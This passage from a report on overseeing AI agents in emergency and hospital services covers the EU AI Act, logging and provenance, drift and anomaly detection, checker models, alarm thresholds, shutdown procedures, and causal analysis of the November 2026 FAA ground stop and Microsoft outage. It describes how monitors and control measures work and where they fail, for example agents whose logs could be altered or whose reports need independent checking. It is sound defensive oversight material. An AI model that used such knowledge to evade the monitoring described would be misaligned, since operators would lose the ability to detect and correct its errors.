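The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on "high-risk" systems and does not require a person to approve every action. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that these systems include AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, separately includes systems that rank emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients.

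An agent that controls load-shedding would probably count as a safety component. One that isolates servers might not, because the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. An agent that only drafts flood alerts doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The legal classes don't match the procedure's ratings, because wrongly isolating a hospital server can do more harm than many high-risk systems can.

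Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness is not enough, since its doctors did worse with flawed advice even after 20 hours of training.

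Proving that a reviewer was biased is also difficult because, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes, it requires knowing the right outcome. Developers must state how accurate their systems should be, which gives overseers a benchmark. Fairness has no equivalent benchmark, because EU law on discrimination has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics.

For high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This clearly covers a model that retrains on its own records, but it is less clear whether it covers an agent whose model stays fixed while its memory fills with past decisions.

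None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The duties for uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and emergency calls, were due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. A hospital's triage agent could fall under either date, depending on whether it counts as a medical device.

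## Monitoring agents in operation

A person who approves actions one at a time can miss faults that appear only across many cases, such as longer waits for calls from villages. To find these faults, the operator needs records of what the agents did and how each case turned out.

### What to record

In the earlier flood example, 13 posts rely on one resident's report that a bridge is open, and police report its collapse at 9:40. Suppose one agent reads the posts, a second keeps a map of passable roads, and a third plans ambulance routes.

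| Record | In the flood | What the operator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The text of each post and its time of arrival | Whether the agent had the facts it needed |
| Sources | The post behind the claim "bridge open" | Whether 13 posts are 13 reports or one |
| Tool calls | The map update and the map software's response | Whether the change took effect |
| Messages between agents | The second agent's notice to the third | Where the meaning changed |
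| Approvals | Who accepted a route, when, and what they saw | Whether the reviewer could have noticed |
| Actions | Ambulance 7 leaves by the bridge road at 9:20 | What needs correcting |
| Later outcomes | Ambulance 7 turns back and arrives 35 minutes late | Whether the decision was right |

Reid and colleagues also recommend logging how the receiving agent interpreted each message and giving every running copy of an agent its own identifier. The log should include the versions of the model, instructions and tools, so the operator can match a change in behaviour to an update.

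Outcomes are often the hardest data to collect, because another organisation, such as the hospital that receives the patient, may hold them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of reliable correct answers among the barriers to monitoring, since these often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. The paper draws on 87 papers and three workshops held by the US standards institute NIST. Without correct answers to compare against, a log can show that an agent behaved as usual, but not whether it was right.

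### Finding everything that depended on a wrong claim

A provenance record links each item to whatever produced it and whatever used it. W3C PROV, a widely used web standard, represents data, the activities that use or produce data, and the people or software responsible. In the flood, the record would link the resident's post to the claim that the bridge is open, then to the map entry and the routes planned from it.

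When the police report arrives, the operator follows the links back from the map entry and finds that it was based on one post. The operator then follows the links forward and might find that six routes, a public warning and a note in an agent's memory were based on the entry. The operator can radio the ambulances already on the road, replan the other routes, and correct the warning and the note. Searching the logs for "bridge" would be less reliable, because it would miss an arrival time that an agent had calculated from one of the routes.

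In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) applied this method to metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, a physics model scores the possible settings and an LLM agent chooses one. Each choice informs the next, so an error at layer 2 can affect thousands of later layers. The researchers showed how to trace a faulty choice back through the LLM's response and prompt to the sensor data, and forward to every later result that used it. They used a workflow that imitates the printer because the printer's live data connection was unfinished. They didn't measure how often tracing finds the real cause.

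A link shows that an agent received an item, but not that the item affected its decision. If the routing agent reads the whole map each time, every route appears to depend on the bridge, even routes in another valley. Recording which roads each route uses would narrow the search. Links can also be missing, for example when an agent repeats a claim without naming its source. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), systems often record sources or tool calls but rarely combine these with the evidence for each claim, the history of memory entries and links between agents. None of the benchmarks it covers tests the whole chain.

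Even simple labels can help. Reid and colleagues suggest labeling shared files with who created them and on what evidence. In AI Village, such a label would have shown that an agent had created the empty contact list itself rather than found it.

### The Five Eyes advice

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to monitor an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs. They want operators to watch prompts, tool calls, memory, reasoning, decisions and actions for signs of bias, emerging data drift and other unusual patterns. They also recommend:

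- recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved;
- keeping a unified log of exchanges between agents, and denying agents write access to logs;
- defining normal behaviour, with alerts or pauses when an agent departs from it;
- comparing the agent's current goals with the approved ones before it acts;
- using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

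The agencies don't say which groups to compare, what counts as a sign of bias or how large a departure should trigger an alert. They acknowledge that logs can grow very large and that their data is often "repetitive, loosely structured, or superfluous to effective oversight".

Some of the repetition is avoidable. If an agent rereads 20 pages of instructions at each of 50 steps, a log that stores every prompt in full will contain 1,000 pages of instructions. Storing the instructions once and recording only a version number at each step reduces this to 20 pages.

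Gaps in agents' logs can be hard to fix. A tool may work outside the area the operator monitors, so the log shows the agent's request but not everything the tool did. Agents on different computers may also keep separate logs. Research cited by Rao and colleagues found that communication delays make it impossible to record all agents' states at the same instant. Operators can still preserve the order of events, even if the computers' clocks disagree, by giving each message an identifier and noting which earlier message it answers.

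An operator can test whether its logs are usable before anything goes wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of completed cases from the logs alone, then measuring how accurate the reconstructions are and how long they take.

### Running the agent without authority

Before giving an agent any power to act, the operator can run it alongside the existing process, as in the silent trials that Ahn recommends for hospitals. Dispatchers handle calls as usual and don't see the agent's choices.

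Suppose the agent and the dispatchers disagree on 6% of 5,000 calls. Reviewers would examine all 300 disagreements, and the agent will have been right in some of them. They should also check a random sample of the agreements, because an agent that learned from the dispatchers' records may share their errors. If they check 300 of the 4,700 agreements and find no shared errors, there could still be up to about 47 among all the agreements, based on the rule of three at 95% confidence.

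When an agent runs on live cases without authority to act, the dispatchers' decisions determine what happens next, so the trial can't show what the agent would do after seeing the results of its own actions. The operator has to simulate those later steps. The trial also can't reveal feedback loops or automation bias, because the agent's choices don't influence the records or the staff. The Five Eyes agencies recommend phased deployment and isolated test environments, but they don't describe this kind of trial.

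### Planted cases, group comparisons and drift tests

Once the agent is in use, the operator can plant cases with known answers among the real ones and block any real-world effects. For example, one medication order in 1,000 could contain an impossible weight. Near misses are also useful once experts have established what the right decision would have been. Planted cases test only for faults somebody has thought of, and invented faults may be easier to notice than natural ones. The operator must also keep planted cases out of the agent's memory and training data, or the test could introduce the errors it was meant to find.

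The most direct way to find bias in operation is to compare error rates across groups, such as districts, languages or types of event. This requires the operator to know each case's group and correct answer. The comparison misses people who never reached the service, and collecting enough cases from a small group may take months.

A drift test looks for change instead of error, so it can start before the outcomes are known. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the current share of each type of case (aᵢ) with its share in a reference period (rᵢ):

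PSI = Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / rᵢ)

If medical calls fall from 50% to 30% of the total, accident calls stay at 30% and other calls rise from 20% to 40%, the index is 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.1 to 0.25 indicate a moderate change and higher values a large one.

The first day of a flood could produce a change of this size even if the agent was working correctly. The test also misses cases where the inputs look the same but the right answer has changed, such as when a bridge closes and calls from the same villages need different routes. Comparing each week only with the week before can miss slow drift, so the reference period should stay fixed until someone has checked a new one.

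Rerunning a fixed set of test cases every day helps locate the cause of a change in an agent's behaviour. The cases don't change, so a shift in the results beyond the usual random variation must come from the agent, its tools or its memory. For instance, a supplier may have updated the model. Detecting drift remains difficult, and participants in NIST's workshops were still asking how to tell when a model has become stale.

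### Anomaly detectors and second models

Other methods examine each run as it happens. *SentinelAgent* (2025) treats a run as a graph and looks for anomalies in single agents, the links between them, and whole paths. In the flood, the anomalies might be a routing agent that suddenly queries the map 40 times, a translation agent that messages the dispatch agent directly, and a route that goes out before any agent has consulted the map.

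In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) measured how well anomaly detection works. They trained neural networks to compress and reconstruct the logs of normal runs, using features such as running time, the number of tool calls and the text of the agents' answers. The software flags a new run as an anomaly if it reconstructs the run badly.

They compared this with using a second model, GPT-4o, to check each agent's input and output. The agents ran on the smaller GPT-4o mini. One test used factual questions to provoke invented answers, and another used questions about stereotypes to provoke biased ones. Each test had 200 runs, half of them faulty. The last column of the table below shows what share of alarms would be real if only 2% of runs were faulty.

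| Fault | Method | Faults detected | False alarms | Real share of alarms at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Anomaly detection | 65% | 12% | 10% |
| Invented facts | GPT-4o as checker | 21% | 6% | 6% |
| Invented facts | Repeating the task three times | 83% | 46% | 4% |
| Stereotyped answers | Anomaly detection | 65% | 33% | 4% |
| Stereotyped answers | GPT-4o as checker | 93% | 11% | 14% |

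When the anomaly detector was tested on invented facts, 85% of its alarms were correct, but only because half of the test runs were faulty. In a service with 1,000 runs a day, 20 of them faulty, it would catch 13 of the faulty runs and raise about 114 false alarms. Solomon and colleagues also had an LLM review the alarms, which cut false alarms by about 60% on average. If the LLM dismissed no real faults, about a fifth of the remaining alarms would be correct.

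The checker probably did better on stereotypes because they are visible in the text, whereas an invented fact can look like a true one. Giving the checker search tools raised its detection of invented facts only to 28%. Each test had 100 faulty runs, so these detection rates are uncertain by up to about ten percentage points.

Solomon and colleagues suggest that the anomaly detector struggled with bias because it came from the model's training, which made biased and unbiased runs look similar. A detector will also learn to treat any bias in the "normal" runs it is trained on as normal. Both methods examine one run at a time, so neither would find the ambulance service's neglect of villages if each decision looked reasonable by itself.

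Updates to an agent system can make its anomaly detector unreliable. In the LumiMAS tests, replacing a tool required retraining the detector, while rewording a task usually did not. Retraining takes only about an hour on an ordinary processor, but someone has to check the new logs first, or the detector may learn to treat drifted behaviour as normal.

A checker can also share the agents' faults. Bosnjakovic compared models from five developers on 14 tests of faults such as flattery and overconfidence, and the developers tended to rank in a similar order across tests. Models from the same developer also differed considerably, so using a checker from a different developer doesn't guarantee that it is independent. A better safeguard is to give the checker evidence the agents didn't write, as Xie and colleagues did with their knowledge base.

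### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose an agent makes errors on 5% of city calls and 8% of village calls. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) while limiting the risk of a false finding to 5%, the operator needs this many cases in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The required sample size is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,060 calls per group. If the villages make 12 calls a day, collecting that many takes 88 days. With ten times as many city calls as village calls, the operator needs only about 680 village calls, which still takes 57 days.

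At that rate, a week-long flood would produce only 84 village calls. With 84 calls in each group and a 5% error rate in the city, the operator could reliably detect a difference only if the village error rate were about 19% or more. Finding no significant difference after such a flood is therefore weak evidence that the agent treated the villages fairly.

Matched cases, in which staff write a village version and a city version of the same call, require fewer calls because both versions are equally difficult. If 4% of pairs fail only in the village version and 1% only in the city version, about 430 pairs are enough to detect the difference. Staff can write the pairs before an emergency, but the results apply only to the kinds of call they include.

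Operators can use simulation to test agents on events that rarely happen. Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults such as a missing agent, a delayed response or contradictory tool results, then checking whether the system contains, amplifies or recovers from them. The operator should also vary the weather, the damage and which information is missing, because 1,000 runs of the same simulated flood only test how the system handles that flood.

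Services can also pool their cases if they use the same version of the agent and define errors in the same way. Ten services with 106 village calls each would then have 1,060. Incident databases are less suitable because each uses its own criteria, as Rao and colleagues note. A list of failures also can't give an error rate without a count of the successful cases. Even with good data, a pooled average can hide a serious problem at one service.

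### Setting the alarm

An anomaly detector scores each run, and someone must choose the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. Solomon and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances the share of faults found against the share of alarms that are real. Half of the runs they used to choose it were faulty. Where faults are rare, that threshold would probably be too low because of the base-rate problem.

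An operator can set the alarm threshold according to how many false alarms staff can check. If they can check 20 a day from 1,000 runs, the threshold should be the score that only 2% of known good runs exceed. The operator can then plant faults to estimate what share of real faults the alarm would catch. If that share is too small, the operator needs a better detector or more staff.

Error counts need a different calculation. Suppose the ambulance service audits 200 village calls a month and normally finds errors in 5%, or ten calls. The standard deviation of that count is about three (√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95)). An alarm set two standard deviations above normal goes off at 17 errors, and one set three standard deviations above goes off at 20.

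| Alarm at | False alarm in one group | False alarm in any of 20 groups | Average time to detect a rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 errors | Every 3.5 years | Every 2 months | 2.3 months |
| 20 errors | Every 31 years | Every 19 months | 5.6 months |

With one group to watch, the lower threshold is clearly better. With 20 groups, the operator could take a closer look when a group reaches the lower threshold and open a formal investigation only when it reaches the higher one. Any wrong action that could kill someone should trigger an alarm, whatever the monthly count.

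Large services have the opposite problem, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. With 50,000 calls per group, error rates of 5.0% and 5.4% would differ significantly. Bosnjakovic avoided this in the model comparisons by requiring differences to be large enough as well as statistically significant. An operator could do the same, for example by ignoring gaps of less than one percentage point unless the errors are severe.

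Separate monitoring can hide a fault that affects several teams. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an invented company with 45 customer-service agents in three groups, each with its own monitoring system. If each group's team audits 200 cases and finds 16 errors instead of the usual ten, no team reaches the lower threshold of 17. But the combined total of 48 errors in 600 cases exceeds the three-standard-deviation limit of 46 for all three groups together.

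Each alarm should go to someone who can act on it in time. An impossible value in a live case should go to the dispatcher on shift, who can hold the action. A sudden change after an update should go to the engineers who maintain the agent. A gap between villages and the city can wait until morning, but it should reach the manager responsible for the service and someone outside the team that runs the agent.

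NIST's workshop participants said it was often unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly. The operator can settle this beforehand by naming a person and a deputy for each alarm, setting how quickly they must respond, and deciding what happens if neither does. The alert should list the affected cases, their sources and any recent updates. Missing logs need an alarm as well, because an agent that stops sending records may not trigger any other alarm.

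## Stopping an agent, restoring service and finding the cause

When an alarm exposes a faulty agent, someone has to stop it, but a service that depends on the agent may then fail. Suppose a hospital's agent assigns beds overnight and makes 40 decisions an hour. A person needs six minutes for each decision, so replacing the agent would take at least four people, and the night shift has only one. Switching the agent off also leaves its current tasks unfinished. If it has just cancelled a patient's intensive-care bed and not yet booked another, the patient will leave surgery with no bed reserved.

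At 2 a.m. a nurse notices that the agent has been treating planned discharges as completed. It has marked 12 occupied beds as free, stopped medication for the patients in them, assigned four new patients to those beds and told the ambulance service that the hospital has room.

### The order of a shutdown

1. Withdraw authority. Staff revoke the access tokens of every running copy, so that the agent can't change records or send messages. They don't wipe its memory, because investigators will need it.
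2. Hold the last safe state. Nobody gives away another bed until a person has looked at it, but treatment already under way continues.
3. Start the fallback. Each ward counts its patients, and a coordinator assigns beds from a whiteboard.
4. Preserve the logs. Staff turn off automatic deletion and copy the logs, memory and version numbers to storage the agent can't alter.
5. Reverse the agent's actions, normally starting with the latest. If staff marked the 12 beds as occupied before cancelling the four new bookings, two patients would hold the same bed. Danger overrides this order, so a doctor reviews the stopped medication at once.
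6. Check what other systems accepted. The ambulance service may still be working from the wrong bed count, and sending a correction doesn't prove that anyone has applied it.

Stopping everything is not always safe. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost reliable radar and radio data on 13 November 2026, it kept aircraft on the ground, but more than 3,500 were already flying, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Those aircraft had to continue and land. Similarly, stopping an agent that sheds electrical load halfway through a rotation of power cuts could leave one district without power all night.

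### What staff cannot reverse

| Action | Can staff reverse it? | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a bed as free | Yes, until a new patient is in it | Correct the record or move someone |
| Telling ambulances to come | Only for those not yet on the way | Redirect the crews by radio |
| Causing a missed dose | No | Ask a doctor whether to give it late |
| Giving a drug | No | Watch the patient and treat any harm |
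| Sending records to the wrong person | No | Warn the patient and ask the recipient to delete them |
| Deleting data | Only from a separate backup | Rebuild it from other records |

A command that seems to reverse an agent's mistake can do new harm. Doubling the next dose does not undo a missed one, and automatically restarting all 12 patients' medicines could restart one that a doctor had stopped for a good reason.

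Staff have to practise the fallback because it may fail in ways the written plan does not cover. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* describes a sign-in outage in September 2020 in which the automatic rollback also failed because its data had been corrupted. Engineers had to change the settings by hand, and Microsoft later expanded its rollback drills and ran them more often. Some customers could not read the company's updates because the page required them to sign in. A hospital would have the same problem if it kept its emergency phone numbers in the system it was shutting down.

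A drill also shows how long it takes staff to take over after the agent stops. If 25 minutes pass before anyone assigns a bed by hand, about 17 decisions are waiting. The hospital can then decide whether to keep more staff on call or let the agent do less at night. Drills slow the service, so most should take place on quiet days, but a few should take place at night with the usual night staff.

### Testing whether an agent caused a failure

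Suppose one of the 12 patients misses two doses of a blood thinner and has a stroke. An investigator can take four steps to decide whether the agent was responsible.

The investigator begins with a timeline of when the agent stopped the drug, when each dose was due and when symptoms appeared. The investigator then finds the action that changed the system, which here is the stop order. The agent's mistaken note about the discharge would have been harmless if nothing had acted on it.

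To estimate what would have happened without that action, the investigator can then compare the 12 patients with others on the same wards who kept their prescriptions. If a nursing shortage meant that half of those other patients missed doses too, the agent's order may have made little difference. The agent's answers vary, so rerunning it several times on the same records would show whether it makes the mistake consistently.

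Last, the investigator tests rival explanations. Some patients have strokes despite taking every dose, so the investigator may only be able to estimate the probability that missed doses caused a particular patient's stroke. The comparison also fails if two faults were each enough to cause the harm. If the pharmacy's computer was down as well, the patient would still have missed the doses without the agent or with a working computer, so by this comparison neither fault would count as a cause. The investigator then has to ask whether each fault would have been enough by itself.

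### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

Three days before the ground stop, the FAA announced that it was expanding an AI planning tool called SMART to all 22 of its regional control centres. SMART predicts congestion from about 200 data streams and recommends changes to flights. Specialists review its recommendations, and local managers decide whether to use them, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. This makes it an advisory tool rather than an agent. In October, more than two dozen lawmakers had asked the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency answered questions about testing and training, and the November announcement did not address those questions. It was reasonable to ask whether SMART had contributed to the ground stop.

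| Date (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 September | SMART begins work around Washington |
| 21 October | A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, fails to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas |
| Late October | Replacement equipment is in place at Amarillo, Texas |
| 10 November | The FAA announces SMART's expansion |
| 13 November, about 3:30 p.m. | After the technician returns to El Dorado, data floods the network |
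| 3:54 p.m. | The FAA stops departures nationwide |
| 8:15 p.m. | Departures resume |

MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports the Department of Transportation's estimate that the ground stop lasted about four hours. Older equipment received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and instability affected 17 of the 22 centres. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though MeriTalk notes that the ground stop did not cause all of them. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports more than 18,000 cancellations over three days and over 1.5 million affected passengers.

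The router installation was the action that changed the system. The best evidence is that the network stabilised once L3Harris blocked the El Dorado and Amarillo sites. The FAA also disabled the routers' broadcasting function at those sites and on about 60 similar routers. An operator with many copies of one agent would need to take the same precaution.

The installation would almost certainly have gone ahead without SMART's expansion, since the technician had first tried it 20 days earlier. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy ruled SMART out on different grounds, saying it was not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers where aircraft are. That does not settle the question, because the failure was in the telecommunications network that carries data to those systems. An investigator would also check whether SMART's data streams use that network. But the routers are enough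 to explain the flood without SMART.

The three-day gap is weak evidence by itself. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that on the day SMART first went into use in September, a construction crew cut a fibre line in New Jersey and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast. The cut line explains that pause without SMART. The previous nationwide ground stop, in 2023, prompted fears of a cyberattack until the FAA found that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

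### Three explanations and a dispute over logs

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Investigators had not yet identified the faulty equipment, so his statement was weak evidence against AI involvement. The case is stronger now because officials have a specific explanation that fits the timeline, though they still disagree with the contractor, and to some extent with each other, about the details.

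| Who | Explanation | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| L3Harris, 30 November | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse | Equipment |
| Bedford, 1 December | The main fibre line had an undetected fault, the technician forced the installation through, and signals from a backup copper line flooded the network | Installation |
| Duffy, 2 December | L3Harris misconfigured a sound router, which sent data round in a loop | The contractor |

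All three could be partly true. Engineers could test them by running the same router and settings on a sound line, then on a faulty one, then with a different router at the other end. Bedford's account came from a preliminary analysis still under evaluation, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. L3Harris said it had asked the router's manufacturer to change the software. The manufacturer's parent company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, told the Associated Press it had received no such request (Travel Noire, 2026).

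Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had not handed over its network logs. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said. L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access and that officials began reading the logs at its headquarters on 14 November. Both statements could be true if the FAA could read the logs but not copy them. Bedford said the agency had also been unable to interview the technician. The logs and an interview could show whether the technician used an AI tool to configure the router. An operator that buys an agent from a supplier should make sure the contract lets it copy the agent's logs.

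The same day, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and audit the FAA's oversight of the company. The request covers possible breaches of contract and false claims, according to UA.News' *US transport secretary seeks L3Harris probe after flight halt*. Duffy has an interest in who is blamed, since he runs the department that supervised the work, but he acknowledged that the FAA's oversight was insufficient.

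### Microsoft's outage of 12 November

The day before the ground stop, Microsoft 365 failed for almost 24 hours. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* quotes the company's preliminary report, which lists three factors in the servers that connect users to email and other services.

| Factor | Effect by itself | Effect in combination |
|---|---|---|
| A defect in a July update | None seen in more than three months of worldwide use | Servers froze under certain loads |
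| Traffic from Teams, a messaging service, moved to the servers that also handle email | Part of normal operation | The load rose and its pattern changed |
| Nearly 14% of server capacity was out of service | None, according to Microsoft | Less room for the extra load |

With 14% of servers missing, each of the others has to carry about 16% more traffic (1 / 0.86). When servers began to freeze, automatic systems redirected their traffic to healthy ones, which then froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive. If all the traffic had still been arriving, the remaining fifth would have had to carry five times their normal load. The failure spread in the same way as in the three-line power grid, and the barriers meant to contain it did not work.

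Engineers took three hours to establish that the remaining servers were overloaded because others had frozen, not because traffic had surged. A precise timeline helps because it shows whether the load rose before or after the first servers froze.

No single factor caused the outage, and Microsoft's account implies that it might not have happened if any one of the factors had been absent. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) attributes the move of the Teams traffic to an automated system, and says that Microsoft's later, full report ruled out the use of AI tools. If an AI agent had moved the traffic, it would have been only partly right to blame either AI or a bug alone.

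That finding rests on Microsoft's own investigation. The company sells AI agents, and outsiders can't check its logs. Its explanation also changed. It first blamed a network capacity upgrade, according to Reguerra's *Microsoft confirms global outage resolved, rules out cyberattack*, and days later blamed the July update. Early explanations often change for innocent reasons, but Microsoft has been slow to correct a wrong one before. After Chinese state-backed hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023, the company published a likely explanation of the theft, but it had not kept the logs that could have proved it, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft finds Storm-0558 exploited crash dump to steal signing key*. Microsoft acknowledged that November that the post was inaccurate but did not correct it until March 2024, according to TechTarget's *Infosec professionals praise CSRB report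 on Microsoft breach* (2024). Even so, the 2026 account is detailed and consistent, and it explains the outage without an AI agent.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* explains that, during the recovery, servers that returned to work froze again under the traffic waiting for them, and the usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change made months earlier. Engineers had to repair groups of servers and restore traffic gradually. Restarting an agent can cause similar problems. An agent that returns to 200 waiting requests could act on many that are out of date. If it learned a wrong rule in July, restoring its memory from June would erase everything it had correctly learned since.

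Hospitals had to use their own fallbacks during the Microsoft outage. In Britain, some staff turned to paper records, some operations were cancelled and urgent cancer referrals were disrupted, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The hospitals had lost email and related services. A hospital would lose more if an agent that assigned its beds or prepared its drug orders stopped.

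### Was there a common cause?

JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages within days of these two. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, calls pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspects a shared supplier, update or dependency, possibly AI. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University thinks something is wrong "in the system itself". Herbert Lin of Stanford considers a common agent very unlikely but can't rule it out.

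Marlin's argument depends on how often such outages normally happen, but Marlin gives no rate. If they are independent and average two a week, about 1.7% of weeks have six or more, and about 58% of years have at least one such week. If they average one a week, about 3% of years have such a week. Journalists also look harder for outages after the first two, which makes a cluster appear larger.

Officials rejected a common cause. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told House lawmakers that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called each one distinct, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne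 Mullin also called them unrelated, but then said an unnamed person in the technology industry believed AI was responsible, because self-repairing code runs faster than older systems can handle. Investigators cannot test this second-hand claim because it does not identify a system, action or time.

A more plausible suggestion is that the outages had separate causes but shared a background pressure to patch software. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI now finds weaknesses in software so quickly that organisations have to patch many old systems at once. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News she was "fairly confident" that this patching was the main reason for the outages. If so, AI contributed to them without any agent touching the systems that failed.

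The two best-documented cases don't fit that account well. L3Harris was replacing a copper line because it was due to be discontinued, and Microsoft released its July update over several weeks to fix an earlier problem. Neither explanation mentions a rushed security patch. In both failures, a change that had seemed safe elsewhere met unusual conditions, and automatic traffic then spread the trouble. L3Harris had done similar work thousands of times, and Microsoft had tested its update on less powerful servers. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, similarly judges that the outages are probably unconnected but the vulnerabilities may not be.

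### Reporting an agent's part in a failure

If SMART had contributed to the ground stop, the public might have learned of it only through hearings and the press. The AI Incident Database also depends on public disclosure, because volunteers and editors compile it largely from published reports. It lists the PocketOS deletion, which the firm's founder described in public, but it would not list a case in which a hospital corrected its agent's bed records without publicizing the error. An entry also cannot settle a dispute about cause, such as whether Kiro or a user's error led to the AWS outage.

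Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities once they establish that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A five-hour outage that engineers fully repair may not count as irreversible. The duty falls mainly on developers, who may not have the operator's logs. The rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty will probably have little effect before then.

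The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires operators of essential services to give a warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report on the likely root cause within a month of that notice. These rules also cover outages without an attacker, so they could apply to one that an AI agent caused. However, the directive does not specifically require operators to say whether an AI system was involved, and the reports go to authorities, not the public.

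Both laws focus on incidents, so they are poorly suited to gradual harm. An ambulance agent that makes villages wait four minutes longer may never cause an event that anyone would report. The AI Act does count breaches of fundamental-rights law as incidents, and these could include discrimination against a protected group, but living in a village is not usually a protected characteristic.

A more useful report would record the agent's version, its permissions, the action it took, who approved the action and what would probably have happened without it. It would also record any check for an agent's involvement that found none. For the ground stop, it would list SMART as an advisory tool with no known effect on the network, and give the evidence. Without such entries, a researcher counting incidents cannot tell whether investigators ruled out AI as a cause of an outage or nobody checked.
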